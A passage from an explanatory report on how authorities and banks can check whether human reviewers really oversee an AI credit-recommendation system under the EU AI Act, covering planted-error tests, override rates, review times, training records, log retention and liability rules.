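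The 100 planted errors solve this problem but make errors about twelve times as common, so the reviewer meets a wrong recommendation every second day instead of about once in five weeks. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so a reviewer who catches 67% during the test may catch a smaller share once it is over.

The bank can reduce this effect by spreading the errors across more people. If 50 reviewers each received ten planted errors in a year, errors would only about double, and the bank could estimate the group's average detection rate to within roughly four percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the reviewers differed a lot. This estimate would show whether the system and the working conditions allow effective oversight, which is closer to what Article 14 requires, though it would not identify a weak individual.

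A regulator might prefer a minimum standard to an estimate. A reviewer has to catch 29 errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors, because someone whose true catch rate was 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). If the test allows one miss, it has to include 46 errors. At nine errors a year, she would need more than three years to encounter 29 real ones.

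Such a test protects the public but fails many good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. To give her about a four-in-five chance of passing, while failing nearly everyone below 90%, the test would need to include about 200 errors and allow 12 misses. A bank is unlikely to give every employee such a long test, but a provider could collect 200 responses from a group of test users before selling the system.

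The test also has to include sound recommendations. To show with the same confidence that she rejects fewer than 1% of them, the bank would have to test her on 299 without her rejecting any. The bank has plenty of ordinary files, but it would have to confirm the right answer for each one it used.

### Override rates

Good tests are expensive, so authorities will be tempted to use figures that the software already produces, most obviously the override rate. That rate is especially misleading when the system is accurate. A perfect reviewer at this bank would override nine recommendations a year, or 0.1%, while one who never opened a file would override none. A few overrides made for bad reasons would hide that difference, so an authority could not tell the two reviewers apart by the rate alone.

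The figure is also easy to manipulate. A manager who feared that 0.1% looked like rubber-stamping might set a target of 2%, or 176 overrides a year. At most nine could correct a real error, so at least 167 would replace a sound recommendation with a wrong decision. Staff could also meet the target with trivial changes, such as adjusting a credit limit by one euro, if the software counted those as overrides.

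An override rate is more informative when the authority knows that the system is often wrong. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the reviewer would receive 880 wrong recommendations a year, and a record of no overrides would be strong evidence that she was not overseeing the system. The authority would need an independent estimate of the system's accuracy, for example from successful appeals.

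### Decision times and training records

Time stamps can disprove a review more easily than they can prove one. If a reviewer approved a recommendation four seconds after opening a 12-page file, she did not read the file. If she took ten minutes, she may have read it or may have been doing something else. Even a log showing that she opened a document, such as a letter about a repaid debt, does not prove that she took it in.

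Patterns across many decisions are more useful than the time spent on a single one. An expert might find that the reviewer spends as long on a simple application as on a complicated one, or that her review times fall from ten minutes in the morning to one minute by late afternoon. Neither pattern proves automation bias, but the bank would have to explain either one. The explanation may be innocent, for instance that she reads the files in a batch and enters all her decisions at the end of the day.

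Review times become less reliable once staff know they are being timed. A bank could make the software wait 60 seconds before it accepts a decision. This would remove the four-second approvals from the log, but a reviewer could still wait out the minute without reading the file. The delay might help some reviewers think, but an authority could no longer use short times to find those who do not.

Training records reveal the least about how overseers perform, but an organisation without them is in a weak position, as Uber found in Amsterdam. An authority can learn more from these records by comparing them with other documents. If a reviewer took her course in March and the provider's June instructions revised the system's list of known weaknesses, her training is out of date. If 200 employees all finished a course in exactly the minimum time, that suggests they clicked through it.

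None of these signals depends on an agreed correct answer for each case, so they can be used in disputes like the one about hiring. They are most convincing together. A bank could have an innocent explanation for an approval time of a few seconds, no overrides or many successful appeals, but it would find all three hard to explain.

### What the logs contain

An authority can use these signals only if the system records them. The AI Act requires only remote biometric identification systems to log who verified a result, and the draft standard on logging has the same limit. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the clause on people involved in review appears only in the part about those systems. A more general clause covers events that help a deployer monitor a system, but it is unclear whether it will lead providers to record when a reviewer opened a file and what she did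 with it.

AESIA recommends that systems record both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. An authority could use these records to calculate override rates. To calculate decision times, it would also need to know when the reviewer first saw each case. A bank that expects to defend its oversight should ask for both the action records and the viewing times before it buys the system, because it cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

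Deployers must keep the logs for only six months, which also limits what an authority can find out. An applicant may take several months to complain, and by then the bank may have lawfully deleted the log of her case. In six months, this reviewer receives only four or five wrong recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern in how she handles them.

### Liability claims and contracts

People who are harmed may get evidence by suing. Bauer notes that the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, introduces duties to disclose evidence. It also allows courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This might help a patient whose insulin system recommended a dangerous dose. The directive covers only injury, property damage and lost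 data, so it would not help the refused loan applicant. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in February 2025.

Bauer expects contracts to substitute for the high-risk rules until those rules apply. A bank that cannot verify whether human oversight works could ask the supplier to promise a payment each time the oversight fails. The payment would have to exceed the loss, because the bank will not be able to prove every failure. If it can prove half of them, the supplier has to pay twice the loss for each proven failure for the bank to break even.

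Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. According to Bauer, US law limits these payments to compensation, while English courts can allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and the payment is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest. Even if one did, the payment would go to the bank, and the applicant who was refused a loan over a debt she had already repaid would have no claim to it.
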